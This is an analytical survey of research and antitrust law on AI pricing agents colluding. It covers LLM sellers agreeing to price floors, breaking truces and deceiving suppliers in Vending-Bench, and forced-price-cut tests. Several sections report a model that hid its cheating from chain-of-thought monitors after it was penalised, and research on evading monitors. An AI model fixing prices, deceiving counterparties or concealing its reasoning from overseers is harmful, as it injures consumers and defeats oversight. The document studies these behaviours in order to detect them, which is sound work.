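Suppose A and B can exchange messages before each round of the worked market, and both promise to bid 10. These promises don't change the profits. A still earns 5 by bidding 9 against a bid of 10, so if the market runs only once, neither seller has a reason to keep its promise. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

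A promise can even make undercutting more tempting. If A thinks B is equally likely to bid 7, 8, 9 or 10, A's best bid is 7, which earns about 2.6 on average. If B promises to bid 10 and A believes it, A can bid 9 and earn 5.

Messages are more useful in a repeated market. Sellers can find the ceiling price without talking, but they would struggle to find a common response to a price cut. If they can exchange messages, A and B can quickly agree to bid 5 for three rounds after any bid below 10, so a patient seller that undercut would lose more than it gained. A message that contains only a price is therefore weaker evidence of enforcement than one that also specifies the response to a cut.

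### Experiments with a message channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared markets with and without messages between sellers. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. The agents all ran GPT-4.1, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The five sellers had a cost of $80, and the five buyers valued each lot at $100. The sellers could see each other's earlier asks. In ten of the 20 sessions, they could also send one message per round to the other sellers, and the prompt did not suggest what to write.

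When sellers could send messages, they asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over the session. Trade prices averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Judging by the published intervals, that difference is a little under two standard errors, so trade prices alone are borderline evidence of an effect. The researchers count prices above $90 as supracompetitive because $90 is halfway between the two valuations. But with five lots on offer and five buyers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market, so a price of $91 could just mean that the sellers bargained well.

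The sellers who could talk also earned less, about $451 in total per session compared with $613, though the intervals for these figures overlap too. The figures imply roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers apparently held out for prices that buyers often refused. If the difference in profit is real, fear of a return to competition can't have kept the sellers coordinating, because they would have earned more by competing.

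In another condition, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission any seller that didn't keep healthy profit margins. Trade prices rose to about $96, whether or not an overseer was reading the sellers' messages. The threat gives each seller its own reason to ask for a higher price, and the researchers acknowledge that the sellers may have kept their prices high without colluding.

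Oversight alone lowered the average price to $86.24. If the overseer gave the sellers its highest collusion score, the program limited their messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent symbols such as "↓", which the researchers read as a possible call to lower asks. The lower prices could be due to the restricted channel or to the warning in the prompt that colluding sellers would lose their trading licence.

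The auction in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* is closer to the worked market because nobody could see the current bids. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other, but were not told to coordinate. The post reports price floors and turn-taking schemes from all 13 models it tested. One GPT-4o seller proposed that it win one round by asking 70 while its rival asked 71, and that the rival win the next.

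In the post, OpenAI's o3 read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10, which is a language model's opinion and not a legal finding. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 51% for o3, which was also one of the models tested.

Some high scores went to sellers who could message buyers but not other sellers. In one of these games, Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, for a price of 52. The deal may have shut out rival sellers, but it also resembles an ordinary negotiated sale and is not a price floor agreed among sellers.

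The messages in the post are good evidence that these models readily propose fixing prices, but weaker evidence that the sellers kept to the proposals. Most of the quoted messages name a price or a turn, and few mention a penalty. In a message from one game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained that another seller's aggressive pricing was hurting all sellers, then made another proposal, a minimum of 80, rather than threatening a penalty.

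Neves and Bussmann (2026) found that language-model sellers in a Bertrand duopoly kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. The results differed between English and Portuguese, although the language doesn't change the profit from a price cut. When the sellers could communicate, they also imitated concern about collusion. A message that warns against price-fixing may therefore be weak evidence of how the sender will price.

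### Agreements that sellers break

The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine for a year. In the Arena version, several models compete from the same location. They also deal with suppliers and refunds, so the setting is much less structured than a sealed-bid market.

In one game, three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

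If every customer bought the cheapest bottle, Sol could cut its price by one cent and earn 64 cents on all sales instead of 65 cents on a third of them. The agreement made this cut safer for Sol by specifying what its rivals would charge.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, by Andon Labs' count, Opus 5 broke eleven truces across all runs, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts don't adjust for how many truces each model made, and a model that made more had more to break. To tell whether the truces constrained the agents, an observer would also need to know what happened after each breach. If the other agents only proposed a new truce, breaking the old one was profitable.

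Models differ in how readily they propose such deals. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Its successor Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and in other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

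By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these newer models did not collude, though all three deceived suppliers. They played only four Arena games together. If none of those games contained a deal, the true share of games with a deal could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. The models could also have kept prices high without making a deal.

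### Published prices as signals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand pricing game in which three to eight agents each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. Researchers first gave the sellers a private channel, then removed all direct communication. With the channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent had warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches.

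When the agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers of identical goods also match prices, and the post doesn't report the price level. The matched price could have been close to cost, such as 10.01, or far above it, such as 20. The researchers also don't report forcing a seller to deviate.

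Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. Such similarity can break an agreement as well as produce a tie. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do better together by cooperating but each gains by defecting, the agents could communicate but still all defected at the same time. Two copies in the worked market might promise to bid 10 and then both bid 9, earning 2.5 each. An outsider could mistake these broken promises for a coordinated price change.

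The public board gave the agents a way to signal to each other, whether or not they used it that way. Human firms have used published prices to signal. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares. It alleged that the airlines negotiated through the fare database by announcing increases with future start dates, watching whether rivals followed, and then withdrawing or changing the announcements. The case ended in settlements.

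Signalling costs more in the worked market because every bid is binding. If A raised its bid as an invitation, it would lose its share of the sale. But if the market allowed bids in cents, A could signal with the last two digits at almost no cost. In American spectrum auctions of the 1990s, some bidders ended their bids with the number of a licence they wanted a rival to leave alone.

Removing the message channel rules out an explicit agreement made through it. The sellers could still enforce a high price by watching each other's bids, or each could have arrived at that price independently. Sellers with a channel might also exchange promises and then set the prices they would have set anyway.

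### Private notes and visible reasoning

Private notes give researchers hypotheses to test about a seller's reasons, though they seem to show those reasons more directly. Suppose A ties at 10 and writes that undercutting would start a price war. A is predicting how B would react and suggesting why it bid 10. The prediction is wrong if B would ignore a cut, and the suggested reason is wrong if A would have bid 10 without writing the note, for instance because it favours the ceiling.

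Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the model mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A pricing prompt contains many possible hints, such as the ceiling or a remark about profit, and a seller could follow one of these while writing only about its rival.

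Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planted hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. A seller inclined to charge a high price might also give a plausible economic argument for it.

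Strategic language in the notes can also come from the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues told their sellers to use game theory and market economics when planning a price. A model that follows this instruction will probably write about its rivals' reactions, even if something else determines its ask.

GPT-4.1-mini then scored each seller's reasoning from 1 to 4 for coordination. The score excluded the messages, though the reasoning could still refer to them. Sellers without a channel also showed cooperative tendencies on this measure, even though they did not price above $90 after the first ten rounds. Agrawal and colleagues use "tacit collusion" for signs that a seller means to coordinate without discussing it, which is broader than a definition based on enforcement. One of their examples is a seller lowering an ask by one cent to signal a wish to cooperate. Sol's one-cent cut in the Vending-Bench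 game broke an agreement, so the size of a cut does not reliably show its purpose.

A seller's remarks about the law can be just as misleading. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but later moved towards similar coordination by proposing to set price floors or split up products.

Notes still have some value as evidence. In designs where the program feeds a seller's plan back to it in the next round, the plan can affect its price, as Fish and colleagues confirmed by inserting sentences about price wars. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing it out (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*). A seller can bid 10 every round without reasoning, but one that intends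 to punish a price cut for exactly three rounds has to work out each time how many rounds remain, so its notes are more likely to contain the plan.

Specific plans are also easier to check against later bids. Suppose A writes, before anyone has cut a price, that it will bid 5 for three rounds after any cut and then return to 10. If B later bids 9 and A follows that plan exactly, habit is a poor explanation for A's bids. A general remark that price wars are harmful would be consistent with almost any bid.

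Notes become less useful when developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. With enough training, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention. A developer that penalised sellers for mentioning price wars might likewise remove those mentions from the notes without lowering prices.

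### Agreement in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a court applying it has to find an agreement. High prices that sellers enforce on each other without an agreement do not violate this section.

The leading case on parallel conduct is *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). A suburban Baltimore cinema sued film distributors that had all refused to supply it with first-run films. The distributors gave independent business reasons, and the jury accepted them. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict and said that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement.

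In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court applied this idea to the start of a lawsuit. Consumers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Court rejected the complaint because the companies could each have had their own reasons not to expand. A plaintiff has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct that would be just as likely without an agreement is not enough.

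Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". Common examples are a motive to conspire, conduct that would be against a firm's interest if it acted alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy such as secret meetings. A tie at 10 in the worked market seems to satisfy the second, since each seller could earn 2 more by bidding 9, though a seller that fears a price war would also pass up that gain without any agreement. In the *Flat Glass* case of 2004, a federal appeals court warned that motive and conduct against self-interest may show only that each firm's pricing depends on the others'. Evidence of a traditional conspiracy therefore matters more in such markets.

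Internal writing that mentions collusion may not prove an agreement, as the *Text Messaging* case of 2015 shows. Customers accused the four largest American mobile carriers of fixing the price of text messages. In an e-mail, a T-Mobile employee had called a price rise collusive and opportunistic. Judge Richard Posner's appeals court still ruled for the carriers before trial, because the employee did not set these prices and the word could refer to tacit collusion, which is lawful. A language-model seller's note about a "cooperative equilibrium" could also refer to tacit collusion, and it is uncertain whether the note explains the seller's bid.

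American lawyers have long disputed whether the law should stop there. In 1962 the law professor Donald Turner argued that courts could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Posner replied in 1969 that firms can reach an understanding through their prices and that courts could punish it as an agreement. Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the price, because a court can order a firm to replace a program. Harrington, whose paper defines collusion by its reward–punishment scheme, proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that contain such a scheme, whether or not the firms agreed to use them.

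### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser arrangement in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what they see their rivals do.

In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice reviewed a European Commission decision that accused producers from several countries of coordinating the prices they announced each quarter. The Court ruled that parallel conduct proves concertation only if nothing else plausibly explains it. It appointed experts, who found other explanations. Customers wanted early announcements to help them plan their costs, and the market was transparent enough that each producer learned quickly what the others charged. The Court also held that the announcements to customers were not themselves an infringement,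 since a producer making one could not be sure what the others would do. It annulled most of the Commission's decision.

Anthropic's agents that match prices on a public board are more like the wood pulp producers than like the agents with a private channel. Under *Wood Pulp*, a firm could defend a tie at 10 by plausibly arguing either that its software might have learned to respond to rivals' published prices or that it might have stopped experimenting too early. Both explanations count against a concerted practice, so a court could reject the accusation without choosing between them.

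### Agreement without enforcement

An agreement to fix prices can be illegal even if nobody keeps it. Under the Sherman Act, the agreement itself is the offence, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the firms carried it out. European courts hold that a firm which took part in fixing prices is liable even if it then cheated, unless it had publicly distanced itself from the arrangement. If three firms had agreed to the $2.15 floor in the Vending-Bench game, Sol's cut to $2.14 would not have undone the agreement, though customers suing for damages would have to show that the agreement raised the prices they paid.

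The legal question and the economic one can therefore have different answers, as four versions of the worked market show.

| What A and B do | Is there an agreement? | Is the price enforced? |
|---|---|---|
| They promise each other 10 and bid 5 after any cut | Yes | Yes |
| They promise each other 10, and A bids 9 without any response | Yes | No |
| They never communicate, but each would bid 5 after a cut | No | Yes |
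| They never communicate, and each bids 10 out of habit | No | No |

Messages can be enough to fill in the second column, but the third depends on what happens after a price cut. The conduct in the last two rows is generally lawful under the rules on agreements.

American federal contracting rules have long required bidders in sealed-bid procurement to certify that they arrived at their prices independently, without consulting or agreeing with competitors about prices or the methods used to calculate them. That certificate would be hard to defend if one seller's software had sent another's a message about a price floor. But two firms that separately chose the same language model could sign it truthfully and still submit identical bids.

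### Pricing software and recent law

Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement does not protect a firm from liability. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, an online seller of posters, for agreeing with a competitor that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. The firms used repricing software to carry out the agreement, but people had made it, and the CMA could rely on the contact between them as evidence.

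The CMA's 2021 paper *Algorithms: How They Can Reduce Competition and Harm Consumers* treats the harder case, in which algorithms learn to collude without any human agreement, as a possible harm separate from software that helps firms run an ordinary cartel. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm set the price. A firm whose agent agreed to a price floor in a private channel would therefore gain little from pointing out that no employee had read the messages.

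American courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with firms that use the same pricing service. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court heard a case against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had each licensed software from the same company. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves. The court ruled that the separate licences did not restrain trade under Section 1.

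In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' recent private data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. The same year, New York passed a law against landlords using software that coordinates rents in this way. Such limits would not apply to sellers that react only to published bids.

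California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The bill defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price.

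The same law makes it easier to start an antitrust case under California's statute. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. A court would still need proof of a conspiracy later.

If A and B ran the same language model and each gave it the other's past bids, the model might well fit California's definition of a common pricing algorithm. Thirty ties at 10 would still not break the law by themselves. A plaintiff would need evidence that the two firms had conspired, or that someone had coerced one of them into adopting the recommended price.

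## Tests that intervene in the market

If sellers A and B both bid 10 in all thirty rounds, their bids and notes can't establish how B would have responded had A bid 9. A researcher can test this by making A bid 9 and observing what B does. Researchers can also replace a seller, erase its memory, or change the weight it gives to later profit.

### A forced price cut, step by step

Tran and Yu designed a forced-deviation test for language-model sellers and applied it to the two-seller logit market. The program lets the sellers play as usual, then copies the whole market, including the price history, both sellers' notes and the random seeds for their next answers. In one copy, it replaces one seller's price with a lower one for a single round. After that round, the sellers set their own prices in both copies.

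The researchers measure the rival's response to the cut by subtracting its price in one copy from its price in the other. They also check whether the cut raised the deviating seller's profit by comparing that profit in the two copies over the round of the cut and the next four to eight rounds.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the program cuts one seller's price to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next round of the altered copy and 1.81 in the untouched one. The rival's price is 0.18 lower in the altered copy, which equals the cut, so its response is 1 per unit.

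The copies share random seeds because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If B occasionally bids 9 at random, a forced cut might come just before one of those rounds, and the 9 would look like a reaction. With shared seeds, B bids 9 in both copies and the difference is zero. To check that shared seeds make the copies match, Tran and Yu also copied markets without forcing a cut. Models they ran on their own servers gave identical answers in the two copies 94% to 98% of the time. Models reached through OpenAI's interface, where seeding is only approximate, did so 23% to 45% of the time. The mismatches make the estimates noisier but don't bias them.

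The researchers compare the rival's response with the best-response baseline. In this market, the best price for a seller that cares only about current profit satisfies

$$(p-c)(1-q)=\mu$$

where *p* is its price, *c* its cost and *q* its sales. Against a rival at 1.81 the best price is about 1.62, and against a rival at 1.63 it is about 1.54. The seller's best price therefore falls by 8 cents after an 18-cent cut, or 0.43 per unit. The baseline ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 for the prices and cuts in the study. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds the baseline and the cut doesn't pay.

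The size of the rival's response also determines whether the cut is profitable. A 10% cut from 1.81 gains the deviating seller 0.18 of a round's competitive profit if the rival ignores it. If the rival follows at the baseline rate for one round, the gain disappears. If the rival matches the cut in full for one round, the deviating seller loses 0.24.

### When the lowest bid takes everything

In the logit market, a purely self-interested seller follows less than half of a price cut, so a full match stands out. It doesn't stand out in the worked market, where B's best reply to a bid of 10 is 9 and its best reply to 9 is 8, so a self-interested B also lowers its bid by one unit for each unit of the cut. If B had been tying at 10 out of habit and began to maximise its profit only after losing a sale to a bid of 9, its bid would drop from 10 to 8, twice the size of the cut.

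The table shows what happens when A bids 9 in round 1 and 10 in the next four rounds. Without the cut, A would have earned 15.

| B's rule | B's bids in rounds 2 to 5 | A's profit over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always bid 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 17 |
| Copy A's last bid | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 14 |
| After losing a sale, bid one below A's last bid | 8, 9, 9, 9 | 5 |
| Bid 5 for three rounds after a cut, then 10 | 5, 5, 5, 10 | 8 |

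A loses the most when B has no plan to punish and takes every sale it can. So although enforcement requires that A lose, A's loss doesn't show that B has a punishment scheme.

How low B bids in response is more informative, because a bid of 5 earns B far less than its best reply would. B's return to 10 is also informative, because it earns B 3 when another bid of 9 would earn 5, so a self-interested B has no reason to go back up. If A also started giving the best reply to B's last bid, the price would fall to 6 or 5 and stay there.

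If B copies A's last bid, it never bids below its best reply, so a test of depth alone would miss it. B's bid moves by 1 for each unit change in A's bid, which would exceed the baseline in the logit market but only equals it here, so B would not meet Tran and Yu's criteria for enforcement. B still makes undercutting unprofitable, because the cut costs A 1.

Small forced cuts are best for measuring the depth of punishment. After a bid of 9, B's best reply is 8, so bids of 7, 6 and 5 are all lower than self-interest would justify. After a bid of 6, B earns 1 whether it matches or bids 5, so a punishing bid of 5 would look the same as an ordinary one.

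### Placebos, currency changes and known punishers

Tran and Yu added three checks to the forced cut. The first uses placebos, which are sellers whose instructions or training make only the current round count, so they cannot be colluding. If a placebo reacts to a cut as strongly as the ordinary seller does, fear of later losses isn't needed to explain the ordinary seller's reaction. When the researchers cut one price to its most profitable one-round level, Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, lowered its own price by 0.51 for each unit of the cut, which was more than the baseline, and its placebo lowered its price by 0.48.

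A placebo also undermines some earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that a seller's price rose with its rival's last price, and they treated this as consistent with reward and punishment. With their prompts, a placebo version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b produced a coefficient of 0.21, about twice the 0.103 they found for GPT-4.

Another check multiplies every amount of money by ten. In the worked market, the cost would become 40, the ceiling 100 and the smallest bid step 10. If the sellers were playing any equilibrium, collusive or not, a tie at 10 would become a tie at 100 and the price index would stay the same. A seller that follows a rule based on fixed amounts may not rescale its price. One small model had learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73,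 but the model still added 0.50. Its price index fell from 0.06 to −0.94.

If a seller's index changes with the currency, the seller is following a fixed rule, but a constant index doesn't prove that it is acting strategically. Another model kept an index of 1.17 in both currencies by charging exactly twice its cost while ignoring its rival.

The third check is a positive control, which tests whether the method detects sellers known to punish price cuts. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B sellers to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one round at the competitive price. With these instructions, the rival's response was 1.72 per unit and the cut lost money.

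Positive controls also showed that the test can miss punishment. In the study's trading market, traders who knew an asset's value placed orders alongside random orders from others. Traders instructed to punish responded clearly when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total, random orders kept setting off punishments, and the test found no reliable response to a real deviation. A negative result therefore means little in a market with hidden bids and erratic demand, unless the test can detect a known punisher under the same conditions. In the worked market, a buyer comes every round, so a lost sale reveals the price cut.

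### Equal profits, different reactions

Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more profit. The most revealing comparison is between versions of Qwen3-0.6B trained against two different scripted rivals. One rival played tit-for-tat by copying the model's last price. The other, a "cheater", charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds, unless a costly price war deterred it.

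After training, the researchers paired each seller with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost, slightly above the monopoly price, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so no one could tell the two kinds apart by these prices or profits. The table shows what happened after a 10% price cut in the first training run of each kind, and in a run where the model had trained only against copies of itself.

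| Training rival | Price index | Response per unit of cut | Best-response baseline | Deviating seller's gain, in rounds of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.36 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41 | −0.08 |

The seller from tit-for-tat training had learned that cutting its price was unprofitable, but it had not learned to punish a rival's cuts because its training rival never cut first. When it was paired with a copy of itself, each could have gained by undercutting the other, but neither tried. The seller from cheater training had learned to match cuts because matching won back customers, and this deterred its copy from undercutting. When the researchers put one seller of each kind in the same market, the test correctly identified the one that enforced the price.

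Four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that enforced a high price, though two of the four did so narrowly. In three others, the copies held a high price, but a 10% price cut was profitable. In the remaining two, prices collapsed.

Even the enforcing pairs deterred only large price cuts. In the first such pair, a 20% cut lost money, but cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, partly because the pair was charging more than the monopoly price.

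When the price cut was profitable, the copied sellers had taken turns charging the lower price. This happens if each seller matches the other's last price after one of them cuts. Over nine rounds, the deviating seller is cheaper in five and its rival in four. Tran and Yu calculate that, starting from a price of twice cost, exact matching of this kind gains the deviating seller 0.20 over nine rounds but loses it 0.18 if it continues forever. The test's result can therefore depend on how many rounds the researcher counts.

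Such an echo would be a stronger deterrent in the worked market. A would earn 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, compared with 3 if it stayed at 10. A seller with a discount factor above 2/3 would not cut its price.

No language model learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred the cheater, although doing so would have been profitable. During training, each of the nine runs tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. When the researchers forced a price war in one response in ten and let the model learn from the result, all four runs learned to start one. Three of them then did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. A seller's conduct in training therefore poorly predicts what it will do in other situations, and a test that forces a price cut should start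 from the prices at which the sellers have settled.

Q-learners, which experiment with every price, did find the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience. When patient Q-learners faced each other in the ordinary pricing game, they responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the cut lost money. In the trading market they also earned profits that looked collusive, but the rival never reacted to a deviation, and the deviation was profitable. They had abandoned aggressive orders because random fluctuations made those orders look unprofitable.

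### Models without special training

In the pricing game, Tran and Yu tested nine language models that relied only on a prompt, and only GPT-5.2 punished. In the trading market, 2 of 140 tests on traders that weren't told to punish found a significant response, fewer than the 2.8 expected by chance.

GPT-5.2 used the prompts from Fish and colleagues and reasoned at length before setting each price. It matched a 10% price cut in full, with a response of 1.01 per unit of the cut against a baseline of 0.37. But only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. Another settled so far above the monopoly price that the sellers earned only 0.61 times the competitive profit. Two sessions settled at low prices, and in two more, prices were still falling after 100 rounds. In the remaining session, the two sellers charged very different prices. Average profit across all eight sessions was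 not significantly above the competitive level.

The researchers then rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions from their final state and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched every cut in full. In the session where both prices were 1.81, the sellers returned to that price one round later in five of the six cases. One seller wrote in its plan that it aimed to preserve a "stable $1.81 focal equilibrium".

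To test whether the sellers were only obeying their written plans, the researchers rebuilt the 1.81 session again with the same history and plans, but changed the objective so that only current profit counted. Across four forced cuts, the rival now lowered its price by an average of 0.40 for each unit of the cut, about as much as a self-interested seller would. Its plan still told it to match cuts, but it matched them in full only when later profits counted. This is the study's best evidence that a language model was enforcing a price for the sake of later profits, though it comes from one session that the researchers chose because its prices were high.

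The same test shows why the deviating seller's loss is weak evidence in the logit market. The cuts lost an average of 0.29 against the short-sighted version and 0.28 against the forward-looking one. The conclusion about GPT-5.2 therefore depends on the size of the rival's response, not on whether the cut was profitable.

Open models acting as sellers mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, 79% to 84% of the messages counted proposed acting together. None of them contained a threat, and no trader responded to a forced deviation.

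### What a one-round cut can miss

Tran and Yu acknowledge several limits of the test. A one-round test would miss a seller that tolerates a single low price but punishes repeated undercutting. The test also needs a market that researchers can copy, so to test a company's own pricing agent, they might have to rebuild its market in a simulation or compare forced cuts across similar markets, which would be less precise. Finally, several cuts within one session aren't independent observations. If each GPT-5.2 session counts only once, the data still indicate a response above 0.77 to the 10% cut, but the response to the other kind of cut is no longer clearly above the baseline.

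The choice of models and the small number of runs also limit the conclusions. The trained models were small, GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model in the pricing game, and the researchers didn't test leading models from other companies. With four enforcing pairs in nine training runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used a longer deviation in a study of simulated electricity markets. They trained four power generators by reinforcement learning, without language models, to bid into a small grid. Each received data on its own output and profit and on prices across the grid, but not on the others' bids. The researchers picked three suspicious cases from 18 combinations of demand, costs and grid limits, and applied three criteria for tacit collusion to them.

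The punishment criterion requires one generator to choose its most profitable bid in every round for a while. The result counts as a sign of collusion if the others lower their bids, reduce the deviating generator's profit, and later return to their old bids. This happened in both cases with low demand. In one of them, a generator did not join the two others that punished the deviation, probably because their response was enough. In the third case, with medium demand, the others did not respond in this way, and the deviating generator kept its gain.

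This criterion has no best-response baseline. The other generators might have lowered their bids because that was the most profitable reply to a more aggressive competitor. Their later return to higher bids doesn't rule this out, because a self-interested generator might also raise its bid once that competitor stopped bidding aggressively.

The short-sight criterion concerns how generators behave without most of their memory and patience. Removing these ended the punishment in both low-demand cases, and the researchers count this as support for collusion even though bids did not fall systematically. The result shows that the response depended on memory or patience, but a generator without memory can't react to an earlier deviation, whatever its motive.

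The profitability criterion tests whether a generator could gain by deviating and whether profits would fall below their old level if all the generators then competed. The researchers replaced the learned strategies with a program in which each generator in turn gives its best reply to the others. Profits followed the expected pattern in the two low-demand cases but not in the third. In the worked market, the same procedure would lower the bids from 10 to 9, 8, 7 and then 6, and each seller's profit from 3 to 1. The bids and profits would fall in the same way even if both sellers had been bidding 10 out of habit, because the procedure replaces their reactions with best replies. The criterion can therefore distinguish both explanations from ordinary market power, but it can't distinguish them from each other.

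Prices were above the competitive benchmark in all three cases. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand cases are consistent with tacit collusion, supported in part by market power, and that market power better explains the third.

### Does a response to a cut identify collusion?

Calvano and colleagues forced their Q-learners to cut prices in 2020, and researchers have disputed what the resulting price wars mean ever since. One reason for doubt is that a Q-learner's table contains a price for every situation, including those it has barely seen since it stopped experimenting. A forced cut puts it in one of those situations, and the low price it finds in the table could be left over from early experiments.

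Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin raised a more specific objection in a 2024 paper, *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, by showing that Q-learners also start price wars after a rival raises its price. A seller has no reason to deter a rival's price rise, since it gains customers from one. Tran and Yu repeated this test with their own sellers. In the table, a positive number means the rival's price moved in the same direction as the forced change.

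| Sellers | Response per unit of a cut | Response per unit of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Q-learners | 1.27 | −1.26 |
| Q-learners that value only current profit | 0.23 (not clearly above zero) | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training against the cheater | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training against tit-for-tat | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The patient Q-learners reacted to any change from their usual prices, whether or not it threatened their profit. The cheater-trained sellers followed their rival's prices both up and down, as a seller that copies prices would.

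Defenders of the punishment reading can reply that, in theory, a trigger strategy can respond to every departure from the usual price, including a rise. Some of the learned tables that Chica and colleagues describe do this. Such a strategy deters price cuts just as well as one that ignores rises. So although the price war after a rise makes the Q-learners' strategy look less purposeful, it doesn't make undercutting more profitable.

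The short-sighted Q-learners showed no clear reaction to either change. This is some further evidence that the price wars weren't only an accident of how Q-learners store prices, since such an accident might be expected to make short-sighted learners start price wars too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a learner's patience also affects which prices it tries and keeps during training.

Calvano and colleagues' 2023 distinction between genuine and spurious collusion suggests a further safeguard. A researcher can combine the forced cut with the removal of memory or patience, and treat the response to the cut as punishment only if high prices also depend on memory or patience. The electricity study shows that this combination can give mixed results, because market power can keep prices high after the punishment disappears.

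The disagreement is partly about definitions. If enforcement means that rivals' reactions make undercutting unprofitable, a forced price cut can identify it, whatever rule produces the reactions. If collusion also requires sellers to share an understanding of the strategy, as Harrington holds, a forced cut isn't enough. The cheater-trained sellers enforce a high price but lack this shared understanding. They learned to match cuts to exploit a cheating rival, before they ever met a copy of themselves. When one such pair continued training together, their response to a cut began to weaken, and a 10% cut became slightly profitable.

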